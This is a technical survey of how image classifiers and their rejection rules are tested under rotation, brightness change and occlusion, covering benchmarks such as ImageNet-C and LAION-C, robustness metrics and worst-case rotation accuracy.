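# Testing image classifiers and their rejection rules under rotation, brightness change and occlusion

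## What the tests measure

Image classifiers are programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "fire truck". Most are deep neural networks. Engineers train them on labelled photographs, then measure how often they name the right class on other photographs from the same collection. Outside that collection, the same objects may be tilted, poorly lit or partly hidden, and a classifier with an excellent score can get many of them wrong. Since about 2015, researchers have built tests for such changes. Researchers were already studying classifiers that can decline to answer. The two areas are connected because a classifier that fails on some rotated, dark or covered images should at least decline to answer on those.

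### From a picture to a probability

For each image the last layer of the network produces one number per class, the logits. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. In the review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, the probability of class $k$, with logit $z_k$, is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

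A toy classifier with only three classes (dog, cat and horse) might produce logits of 5, 2 and 1 for an upright photograph of a dog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.94 for dog, 0.05 for cat and the remainder for horse, so the answer is "dog", and the 0.94 can serve as a confidence score. The probabilities always add up to one across the three classes, and no output stands for "none of these", so a photograph of a teapot also comes out as some mixture of dog, cat and horse.

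Training adjusts the network's weights until the average loss on the training images is small. The loss penalizes the network for giving the correct label a low probability. Test accuracy then measures how well the trained network classifies new images. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, states the usual assumption that these new images come from the same distribution as the training images. The distribution is the process that determines which images appear and how often. If photographers almost never photograph sideways dogs, those images barely affect test accuracy, and a classifier could mislabel all of them while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy.

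An early experiment showed that test accuracy and robustness to distortion are separate properties. In *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (2016), Fawzi and Frossard trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then randomly stretched, sheared and rotated the digits. They measured robustness as the average probability that a network gave to the correct digit after distortion. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, cut one network's test error from 1.26% to 0.88%, but its robustness score stayed at 0.90 under mild distortion and rose only from 0.30 to 0.31 under severe distortion. Training with slightly displaced digits raised the severe-distortion score to 0.44, although the test error, at 1.04%, was higher than with dropout alone.

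### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

A shift is a difference between the images used in training and the images that arrive later. Rotation, brightness change and occlusion leave the object and its correct label the same, provided that enough of the object remains visible. This kind of shift is called covariate shift. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a change in the distribution of images, $p(x)$, while the relation between image and label, $p(y|x)$, stays fixed. In semantic shift, objects of new classes appear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes and gives a driving example of each. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has no bicycle class, and familiar road users at night are a covariate shift.

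Researchers apply the term out-of-distribution (OOD) both to altered images of known classes (covariate shift) and to images of classes the classifier wasn't trained on (semantic shift), but the two call for different behaviour. The classifier should still label a rotated dog correctly, but it should reject a teapot if it has no teapot class, because any label it gave would be wrong. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the mainstream approach as expecting models to generalise to covariate shift and OOD detection to catch semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025) even counts images with unusual lighting or style as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle them.

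Yang and colleagues make an exception, however, for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a model may have to reject anything that departs from its training data. Anthony and colleagues likewise treat photographs of skin lesions with ink marks on them as inputs to detect. *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) applies the same standard to ordinary handwritten digits, and expects the classifier to recognise a 1 turned by 60 to 130 degrees as out of distribution. But Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Strike (with) a Pose* that a self-driving car cannot simply refuse to process an unfamiliar object in its path, because it has to estimate at least something about it.

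For a known object under a shift, a right answer seems best, a refusal second best and a wrong answer worst. By that ranking, a detector that flags every rotated image is a poor tool, because it rejects the ones the classifier gets right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticises many out-of-distribution detectors for measuring whether a prediction is unconfident when they are supposed to establish whether the input comes from a different distribution. The criticism is fair for unknown objects. The mismatch matters less for known objects, such as rotated dogs, because the user needs to know whether the answer is right.

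Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the training set. Modas gives the example of a classifier trained with random rotations of up to 10 degrees, which may still fail at larger angles. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain plenty of blur, noise and compression damage, so a model trained on one has seen distortions that were new to earlier models. These collections could well include tilted, dark and partly covered objects too, so a test result means little without a description of the training data.

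### Adversarial perturbations

Poor lighting arises independently of the classifier being tested, whereas an adversarial perturbation is found by searching for a change that makes one particular classifier err. Yang and colleagues count adversarial examples as covariate shift too, which is defensible because the label stays the same, but the search makes them a different kind of test.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) represents an image as a list of pixel values $x$ and a change to it as a list $\delta$ of the same length. The attacker may choose any $\delta$ whose $\ell_\infty$ norm, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is at most a small bound $\varepsilon$. This norm is the largest change in any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, each pixel may go up or down by as much as 3% of the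 range, independently of the others, and a person will hardly notice. To find a damaging $\delta$, the attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any change larger than $\varepsilon$ back within the bound, and repeats. This procedure is called projected gradient descent.

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training itself. With $\theta$ for the weights and $L$ for the loss, the goal is

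$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the bound, and training adjusts the weights to make this loss small on average. In practice, the training program attacks each image and then updates the weights on the attacked version. If the resulting loss is small, no permitted change can fool the network. This guarantee covers only changes within the bound, and a rotation usually lies far outside it. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) observe in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that a slightly rotated image looks much the same to a person, but its pixel values can differ greatly from the original's. If an image shows a black dog against a white wall, rotating it a few degrees changes some pixels along the dog's outline from nearly 0 to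 nearly 1.

Random changes are a much weaker test than changes found by searching for ones that fool the classifier. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that random noise has to be very strong before it fools most networks, whereas an attacker can find a tiny damaging perturbation for virtually any image. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish average-case performance on changes chosen without regard to the classifier from worst-case performance on changes tailored to it. They also complain that "robustness" has often come to mean adversarial robustness alone. In this literature, "robust classifier" usually means an adversarially trained one, and the phrase does not imply that the classifier handles rotated images well.

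A rotation test can measure average-case or worst-case accuracy, and Engstrom and colleagues measured both. For average-case accuracy, the tester rotates each photograph by one randomly chosen angle. For worst-case accuracy, the tester tries every angle on a grid and counts a photograph as correct only if the classifier classifies it correctly at every angle.

### Declining to answer

A rejection rule consists of a confidence score and a threshold. If an image's score reaches the threshold, the classifier outputs a prediction. Otherwise it abstains, and the image may go to a person. Coverage is the share of images that get a prediction, and selective risk is the error rate among those predictions. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if correct predictions tend to have higher scores than wrong ones.

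*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports results on unshifted images. Its classifier, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, was wrong on 708 of 10,000 test images (7.08%). One rejection rule used the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of how evenly they spread over the classes, with a threshold chosen on 1,000 separate images. Under this rule, the classifier answered on 84.82% of the test images and was wrong on 2.05% of those. The rule withheld about 1,520 answers, of which about 530 were wrong and nearly 1,000 were right. The statistical guarantee behind the threshold assumes that future images come from the same population as the 1,000, and Gogulapati makes no claim for shifted images.

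Suppose the dog photograph is now rotated by 90 degrees and the threshold is set at 0.8. If the logits for dog, cat and horse become 2, 4.5 and 1, the classifier answers "cat" with a probability of 0.90, and the rule accepts the wrong answer. If they become 1.5, 2 and 1, "cat" still comes first, but with a probability of 0.51, so the rule withholds the answer. Plain accuracy counts both cases as the same mistake, but only the first gives the user a wrong answer. A test of a rejection rule therefore has to record confidence as well as correctness.

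Both outcomes occur in real classifiers. Alcorn and colleagues placed 3D models of vehicles in random poses and showed the images to Inception-v3, a Google classifier. It correctly labelled a fire truck in its usual pose with a confidence of 0.99, but in unusual poses it labelled the truck a school bus and a fireboat, each with a confidence of 0.98. Such high confidence was unusual. Across all objects, the typical confidence was 0.41 for right answers and 0.21 for wrong ones, so a threshold would have rejected many of the errors and also many correct answers.

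The results also depend on which score the rejection rule uses. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) shows LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, classifying a handwritten 1 as a 2 when it is rotated by 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, with high softmax probability in both ranges. The method proposed in the paper outputs a separate uncertainty estimate along with the class probabilities, and a rejection rule could use that estimate to withhold the misclassified digits. The figure shows only one digit, so it doesn't measure how often this works.

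The problem seems to persist in more recent work. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested rejection on sheared, rotated and moved versions of a toy data set of two interlocking crescents of points, and on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the shift grew, the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". The paper also distinguishes a good rejection rule from good calibration, which is agreement between stated confidence and how often the classifier is right. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, greatly improved calibration on ordinary photographs but did not bring the rejection rule closer to the ideal one. A good rule ranks errors below correct answers, and rescaling the logits does little to change that order.

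### A short history

The option to reject is much older than deep learning. Gogulapati traces it from C. K. Chow's work on the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition to the 2010 formal theory of Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, which Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv later applied to deep networks.

Systematic tests of shifts began separately. Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard with first observing, in 2015, that small rotations and translations can fool neural networks. In 2016, Fawzi and Frossard extended their tests to "nuisance variables", their term for geometric distortion, occlusion, changes of illumination and anything else that doesn't change the true label. They found the leading photograph classifiers of the time only mildly robust. From 2017, Engstrom and colleagues studied rotation and translation in detail and found that even small random transformations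 could reduce a standard classifier's accuracy by up to 30%. Mądry and colleagues published their version of adversarial training the same year, and for some time adversarial perturbations drew most of the attention.

Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark for everyday image damage, in 2019. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. Brightness is one of the 15. Rotation appears only in ImageNet-P, a companion set of short image sequences, and neither set includes occlusion.

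By 2025 ImageNet-C had become a much less useful test of robustness. Li and colleagues tested 58 models and found that scores on it had levelled off, which may mean that the models are robust or only that their training data contained many of the same corruptions. They built six deliberately artificial distortions to replace it, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers on these. Two of the six cover parts of the object with shapes or image patches, one changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern, and none rotates the object.

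## Building the test set and choosing the measure

ImageNet-C is still the usual starting point for these tests, but of the three shifts, it includes only brightness, so a tester has to build the rotation and occlusion tests. Some of the tester's choices change which classifier ranks first.

### Which transformations to include

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by using software to apply 15 corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 altered copies of every photograph, or 3.75 million images in total. Where possible, the software varies the corruption from image to image, so the fog, for example, differs between photographs. Smaller editions include CIFAR-10-C, made in the same way from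 the CIFAR-10 photographs.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, pointed out that the list is lopsided, since seven of its 15 corruptions are noise or blur while some common changes are missing. They proposed three criteria for choosing a better set and tested them on a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, which they trained to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish.

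Completeness means the set should cover most of the changes that occur in real use. Laugros and colleagues collected 17 candidate changes from settings such as video surveillance, production lines and self-driving cars. These included rotation, brightness change and occlusion.

Virulence means that a change must do some harm. They measured harm with the robustness ratio, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the same images unaltered. They kept Gaussian noise, which gave a ratio of 0.81, and dropped JPEG compression and quantization (rounding the pixel values), which gave ratios above 0.97. Dropping harmless changes makes sense for a general benchmark, where they only dilute the average, but less sense for someone who needs to know whether a particular classifier copes with dim light, since "no effect" would be a useful result. Also, a change that is harmless to one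 ResNet-18 may hurt a different network.

Non-overlap means no two changes should test the same ability. To check this, they trained one copy of the network on each change and tested it on the others. Under defocus blur, the standard network had a ratio of 0.61, which rose to 0.98 after training on defocus blur and to 0.89 after training on zoom blur alone. Training on one noise likewise raised the ratio under the other noises, so they kept one noise and one blur. Ten changes met all three criteria, including rotation, brightness change and occlusion. They saw no overlap outside the noises and blurs, so a good result under one of these three shifts is no evidence about the other two.

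Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, later put a number on overlap. Take two corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, a network $m_1$ trained on the first, a network $m_2$ trained on the second, and a standard network $s$. With $R_c^m$ for the robustness ratio of network $m$ under corruption $c$, the score is

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{s}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}$$

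Each fraction is the gain from training on the other corruption divided by the gain from training on the corruption being tested. For the two blurs above, training on zoom blur improves the score on defocus blur by 0.28, compared with 0.37 for training on defocus blur itself. Training on defocus blur improves the score on zoom blur by 0.14, compared with 0.18 for training on zoom blur. The two fractions average 0.77, where 1 would mean complete overlap and 0 none.

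Within ImageNet-C, the corruptions that damage fine texture overlapped heavily. This agrees with an earlier argument in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) that robustness to one kind of damage to fine detail tends to come with robustness to others. But when the researchers masked a randomly placed square in each image, this occlusion had zero overlap with all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. They also tested four networks with good ImageNet-C scores on the masked images. Three made roughly 10 to 14% more errors than an ordinary ResNet-50, and the fourth did no better. Occlusion therefore needs its own test, even for a classifier with a high ImageNet-C score.

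### How far to go

The changes need to be strong enough that some classifiers fail, but weak enough that people can still name the object. To find this range, Laugros and colleagues started with a tiny change and increased it step by step while testing the standard network. The range starts where accuracy begins to fall and ends where the change becomes "visually disturbing for humans". For occlusion, this gave square masks of 5 to 15% of the image size. The upper limit is rather loose, because a picture can look unpleasant long before people misname what is in it.

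The alternative is to measure where people fail. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, did this with 7,718 online participants and 14 corruptions, brightness among them. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories. The researchers wanted a common scale of damage, because a software setting has no fixed effect on what people see. The same increase in brightness can wash out a light photograph and make a dark one clearer. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original visual information survives, and defined the damage to an image $x$ that becomes $x'$ as

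$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \max\big(0,\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\big)$$

On this scale, 0 means no visible damage and 1 means nothing of the original is left. Human accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and much faster after it. The turning point varied by corruption and was about 0.8 for one kind of noise. It is a sensible upper limit for a test because beyond it a classifier's errors begin to resemble people's.

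The five presets of ImageNet-C cover only part of this scale. For brightness they cover 59% of it, while settings that Shen and colleagues drew at random covered all of it. Gaps like this can change which network scores better. Under Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with damage below 0.5. One network did better than a closely related one on its Gaussian-noise images, but worse when the researchers averaged over the entire scale.

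Their method can't grade rotation because VIF works only for changes to pixel values, so a tester has to use the angle itself. The human curve also depends on viewing conditions. People who see each image for 200 milliseconds will fail at milder changes than they would with time to look, so the upper limit comes out lower than it would for, say, a radiologist studying a scan.

Comparisons between people and classifiers are sensitive to such details. None of the 21 models that Shen and colleagues tested matched average human accuracy over the full range, although the best three beat people on images with very heavy noise. In Li and colleagues' tests a year later, the best models kept up with people, who had 2.5 seconds per image and a cash bonus for doing well. The models may have improved somewhat, but the images were also very different. Li and colleagues deliberately included distortions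 that are hard for people, whereas most of the earlier corruptions were everyday ones such as blur and frost.

In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) left out severity 5, the highest in ImageNet-C, because it often hides the object so thoroughly that classification becomes impractical. They were studying how to remove the trace of a corruption from a model's internal representation of an image, and an unrecognisable object is of little use for that.

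Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, kept severity 5 because they wanted ambiguous images. In one of their examples, a photograph of a dog loses contrast until only a silhouette is left, which looks like a black cat. In another, noise closes the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looks like an 8. A pool of classifiers supplied the new labels, so the examples do not establish what people would answer. Still, a covariate shift is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, and at this severity it arguably doesn't. A test that keeps the original labels would mark a classifier wrong for answering "8", even though the image now looks like an 8.

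Images that have lost the evidence for their true class distort a test of a rejection rule even more than a test of accuracy. Declining is the best response to them, and a lucky correct guess should not count in the classifier's favour. It seems better to score these images separately from those that are still recognisable, such as a rotated photo of a dog.

### Whether the shift is new to the classifier

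Training on a change makes a classifier much better at handling it, as the blur results above show, so a high score under rotation may only mean that the classifier saw rotated objects during training. Many training programs apply small random changes to every image, a practice called augmentation. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test corruptions and asked researchers to state whether they had done so. They allowed standard cropping and mirroring, but admitted that cropping overlaps with translation.

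This kind of bookkeeping worked while researchers trained on ImageNet and knew what was in it. Nobody has looked through the hundreds of millions of web images used to train newer models. Li and colleagues searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related concepts, and easily found images with similar damage.

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to get around this. Besides the covering shapes, image patches and brightness checkerboard, its distortions rebuild a photograph as a mosaic of small pictures, slice it into displaced strips with shifted colours, or redraw it as bent vertical lines. The photographs come from 285 ImageNet classes, which they merged into 16 broad ones such as "bird", "boat" and "chair" so that people could take the same test. Each broad class has 273 photographs, and with six distortions at five strengths the total is 131,040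 images. They chose this number so that a difference of 3% between two models would be statistically significant. They also removed photographs that showed objects from two of the classes. They tuned the top strength of each distortion until either people or a common vision model did no better than guessing, which is about 6% correct with 16 classes.

Two numerical results support the claim that LAION-C is less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C. First, LAION-C lay about 70 units from the LAION images and ImageNet-C only about 40, using a distance computed from the features that a neural network extracts. Second, average accuracy stayed near or above 60% on ImageNet-C but was much lower on LAION-C. LAION-C also separated models better. Across nine models trained on web images, scores had a standard deviation of about 27%, compared with about 10% on other common benchmarks.

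Difficulty alone is weak evidence that a picture is unfamiliar, because a picture can also be hard when the distortion has destroyed the object, and the designers tuned their hardest level to push accuracy towards chance. The feature distance is better evidence, although it too depends on the network that computes it.

The purpose of the test determines whether it matters if the training set already included rotation, brightness changes or occlusion. An engineer fitting a classifier to a warehouse camera wants to know whether it recognises boxes in poor light, even if dim boxes were in the training set. A researcher who claims that a new training method helps classifiers cope with the unexpected needs a shift that the classifier hasn't seen. LAION-C is suited to the researcher's test, but no camera would produce its images.

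### Which number to report

The simplest measure is accuracy on the shifted images. It can rank classifiers differently from the robustness ratio, even when accuracy drops very little. Suppose the same brightness change lowers classifier A's accuracy from 96.26% to 94.93% and classifier B's from 87.25% to 87.05%. A is still more accurate on the shifted images, but B has the better robustness ratio.

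| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on shifted images | 94.93% | 87.05% | A |
| Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | 1.33 | 0.20 | B |
| Robustness ratio | 0.986 | 0.998 | B |
| Growth in the number of errors | 36% | 1.6% | B |

B scores better on three of the four measures, but A is the better choice for use because it classifies nearly eight more images in every hundred correctly under the change. The other three measures describe how much of a classifier's ability the change removes, which is useful for studying the change. However, a classifier can score well on them because it had little ability to lose, and even random guessing keeps a ratio of 1 under any change.

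ImageNet-C has its own summary score, the mean corruption error. Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

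Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, and lower scores are better. They divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a brightness change does. A ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 57 for brightness, meaning it made 57 errors for every 100 of AlexNet's. It scored 89 for glass blur, and its mean over all 15 corruptions was 76.7. Brightness makes up only a fifteenth of that mean, so a classifier could become much worse in bright or dim light without changing the mean much.

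The mean corruption error rewards a classifier for being accurate in general, so the benchmark also has a relative version that subtracts the error on clean images:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Over the several years from AlexNet to the ResNets, the mean corruption error fell steadily, but its relative version suggested that robustness had declined slightly. The newer networks made fewer errors on damaged images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images.

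Even with a fixed formula, the ranking of classifiers depends on which corruptions are in the test set. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports mean corruption errors for networks trained with two popular kinds of augmentation: TrivialAugment, which applies a random operation to each training image, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images. TrivialAugment had the lower error on ImageNet-C (70.3 against 71.7) but the higher error on ImageNet-C-bar, a benchmark with other corruptions (75.5 against 71.4).

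All of these are average-case measures. For $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and a set $T$ of transformations, worst-case accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{t \in T}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(t(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

where the bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single wrong answer loses the image. Imagine ten photographs, each tested at ten angles. One classifier fails at a single angle on every photograph, so its average-case accuracy is 90% and its worst-case accuracy is 0%. Another fails at all angles on two photographs and never on the other eight, so it scores 80% on both. Neither ranking is wrong. If a camera sees each object once at a random angle, the average is the relevant figure. If someone can choose the angle, or if a single failure while an object turns is enough to cause harm, the worst case is. Worst-case figures are comparable only between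 tests with the same set of transformations, because adding one more angle can lower the score but never raise it.

A tester without correct labels can still measure stability. With ImageNet-P's short image sequences, such as a photograph slowly rotating, the tester counts how often the predicted class changes from one frame to the next. Shen and colleagues compared predictions before and after a corruption, and found one model that was more accurate under noise than another but less consistent. Stability is a poor substitute for accuracy, however, because a classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly stable.

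Readers can calculate the loss and the ratio from clean accuracy and accuracy at each severity, which take little space to report. They need the results for each image to calculate worst-case accuracy.

### Software or a camera

Nearly all of these tests use software to alter existing photographs. The altered copy shows the same object against the same background, so if the classifier labels the original correctly and the copy incorrectly, the change caused the error. Islam and colleagues make this comparison stricter by keeping only images that every classifier in their pool labels correctly before the change.

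Photographs of real shifts rarely come in such pairs. Zaigrajew and colleagues used the Counteranimal collection, which contrasts animals on their usual background with the same species on an unusual one, such as polar bears on ice and on grass. Models of the CLIP family, which learn from images and their captions, do noticeably worse on the unusual backgrounds. But the two groups contain different photographs, so some of the drop could come from differences in the animals' pose, distance or lighting. Labels can also be wrong. The same researchers gave up on MetaShift, another collection of natural photographs, after finding pictures labelled "dog" or "cat" that showed neither.

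Software doesn't fully reproduce real conditions either. It can darken a photograph by lowering every pixel value, but a camera in a dark room also produces noise, as Hendrycks and Dietterich mention when explaining why their benchmark includes noise. A classifier that passes the software test could therefore still fail on photographs taken at dusk. Software tests can also introduce unintended changes. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so each image has slight compression damage in addition to the intended corruption. A careful tester would save the unaltered images in the same way before comparing.

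A tester can get some of both by fixing a camera in place and changing only the lamp, the angle of the object or a screen in front of it. This takes far more work per image than altering existing images with a program.

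## Measuring accuracy under rotation

Rotating a photograph also blurs it slightly, cuts off its corners and leaves gaps that the software has to fill. Any of these side effects could make a classifier fail, so a tester needs to know how large they are before attributing a failure to the angle.

### What the software does to the picture

Put the origin at the centre of the image. A rotation by an angle $\theta$, followed by a shift of $\delta u$ pixels horizontally and $\delta v$ pixels vertically, moves the pixel at $(u,v)$ to

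$$R_\theta \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{with the rotation matrix} \quad R_\theta = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

Engstrom and colleagues used this form because they tested rotation and translation together. For rotation alone, both shifts are zero.

After an image is rotated by an angle $\theta$ about its centre, a point at distance $r$ from the centre is $2r\sin(\theta/2)$ from where it started. In an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, the midpoint of an edge is 112 pixels from the centre, so a 10-degree rotation moves it about 19.5 pixels. A corner moves nearly 28 pixels. An object near the edge therefore changes position as well as tilting. To test the effect of tilt alone, a tester can rotate the image around the object's own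 centre, although this usually leaves a larger empty area to fill.

Rotated pixels rarely land exactly on the pixel grid, so for each pixel of the new image, the software finds the matching point in the original and mixes the four pixels around it. In bilinear interpolation, which Engstrom and colleagues used, nearer pixels get more weight. If the point lies 0.3 of a pixel to the right of one pixel and 0.6 below it, that pixel gets a weight of 0.28, its right-hand neighbour 0.12, the pixel below it 0.42 and the diagonal one 0.18. The mixing softens fine detail, which probably matters more in a CIFAR-10 photograph, only 32 pixels wide, than in a large one. Turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees need no interpolation because every pixel lands exactly on the grid.

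A tilted square also sticks out of its frame. Take a square with sides of length 1 and turn it by an angle $t$ between 0 and 90 degrees. At each corner, a right-angled triangle protrudes. If its longest side has length $h$, the other two have lengths $h\sin t$ and $h\cos t$. Each side of the turned square consists of one of these shorter lengths, a stretch of length $h$ inside the frame, and the other shorter length, so $h(1+\sin t+\cos t)=1$. Subtracting the four triangles from the square leaves

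$$1-2h^2\sin t\cos t=\frac{2}{1+\sin t+\cos t}$$

A square picture rotated inside its frame keeps about 93% of its area at 10 degrees, 85% at 30 degrees and 83% at 45 degrees, which is the minimum. At 90 degrees the whole picture fits again. The gaps inside the frame have the same total area as the corners that were cut off, so after a 30-degree turn the software has to fill about 15% of the image. Engstrom and colleagues filled the gaps with black in their main tests. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, avoided gaps by turning photographs only by multiples of 90 degrees, but this excludes the small tilts common in ordinary snapshots.

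Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, provide a check on how much these side effects matter. They rotated ImageNet photographs by a random multiple of 45 degrees and measured accuracy, then rotated the damaged photographs back by the known angle and measured it again. The objects were now upright, but the corners were still missing and the photographs had been interpolated twice.

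| Classifier | Original | Rotated | Rotated and turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 49.0% | 70.8% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4% | 58.8% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 67.0% | 75.3% |

The damage accounts for about 2 of the 10 to 24 percentage points of accuracy lost. Four of the eight possible angles are multiples of 90 degrees and do no damage, so the loss from damage at the other four must be about twice as high, at 4 or 5 points. Most of the loss still comes from the orientation. The check needs no new images, and any tester can repeat it at the angles of interest.

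### Random angles and worst angles

Engstrom and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet). They chose each image's transformation within this range in four ways. The mildest test applies one random transformation. Worst-of-10 tries ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. Grid search tries all 775 combinations of 31 evenly spaced angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The fourth method follows the gradient of the loss, as in an adversarial attack, but adjusts only the angle and the two shifts instead of individual pixels.

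For rotation without shifts, the standard classifiers did as follows.

| Images | Upright | Random angle | Worst of 31 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 95.68% | 70.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 75.36% | 24.71% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 67.90% | 44.98% |

At a random angle, the ImageNet classifier's accuracy drops by 8 points, which many users could accept. The drop in the worst-case column is much larger. For 31 of every 100 photographs, the classifier is right when the picture is upright but wrong at some angle within 30 degrees. On CIFAR-10, this happens for 68 of every 100.

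Shifting an image as well as rotating it lowers accuracy further. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 66.17% under the worst shift alone, 24.71% under the worst rotation alone, and 2.80% under the worst combination of the two. On ImageNet, accuracy under the worst combination is 31.42%. Standard training already includes random cropping, which moves the object within the frame and also helps a little against rotation. Without it, the ImageNet classifier's accuracy at the worst angle drops from 44.98% to 34.17%.

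Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that cause errors for 50 ImageNet photographs and found that they fall in scattered bands. A classifier may therefore get an image wrong at a small angle, right at a larger one, and wrong again further on. Testing only at 30 degrees would miss many of these errors. Most images were misclassified on only a small part of the grid, but a considerable minority were misclassified on a fifth of it or more. An unlucky camera angle is enough to cause an error on those images, even if nobody is searching for errors.

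### Why following the gradient fails

Gradient search is the standard way to find pixel changes that make a classifier fail, but it works poorly for finding such rotations. The standard classifiers had the following accuracy under combined rotation and shifts.

| Search method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
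| Worst of 10 random ones | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Full grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search lowered accuracy about as much as a single random guess did, and far less than ten random guesses did.

A gradient search can miss the angle and shift with the highest loss. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual images as a surface over angle and shift, and the surface had many separate peaks, most of them low. The gradient only gives the uphill direction at the current point, so a search that starts near a low peak climbs it and stops there, even if a much higher one is a few degrees away. On MNIST the surface had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction.

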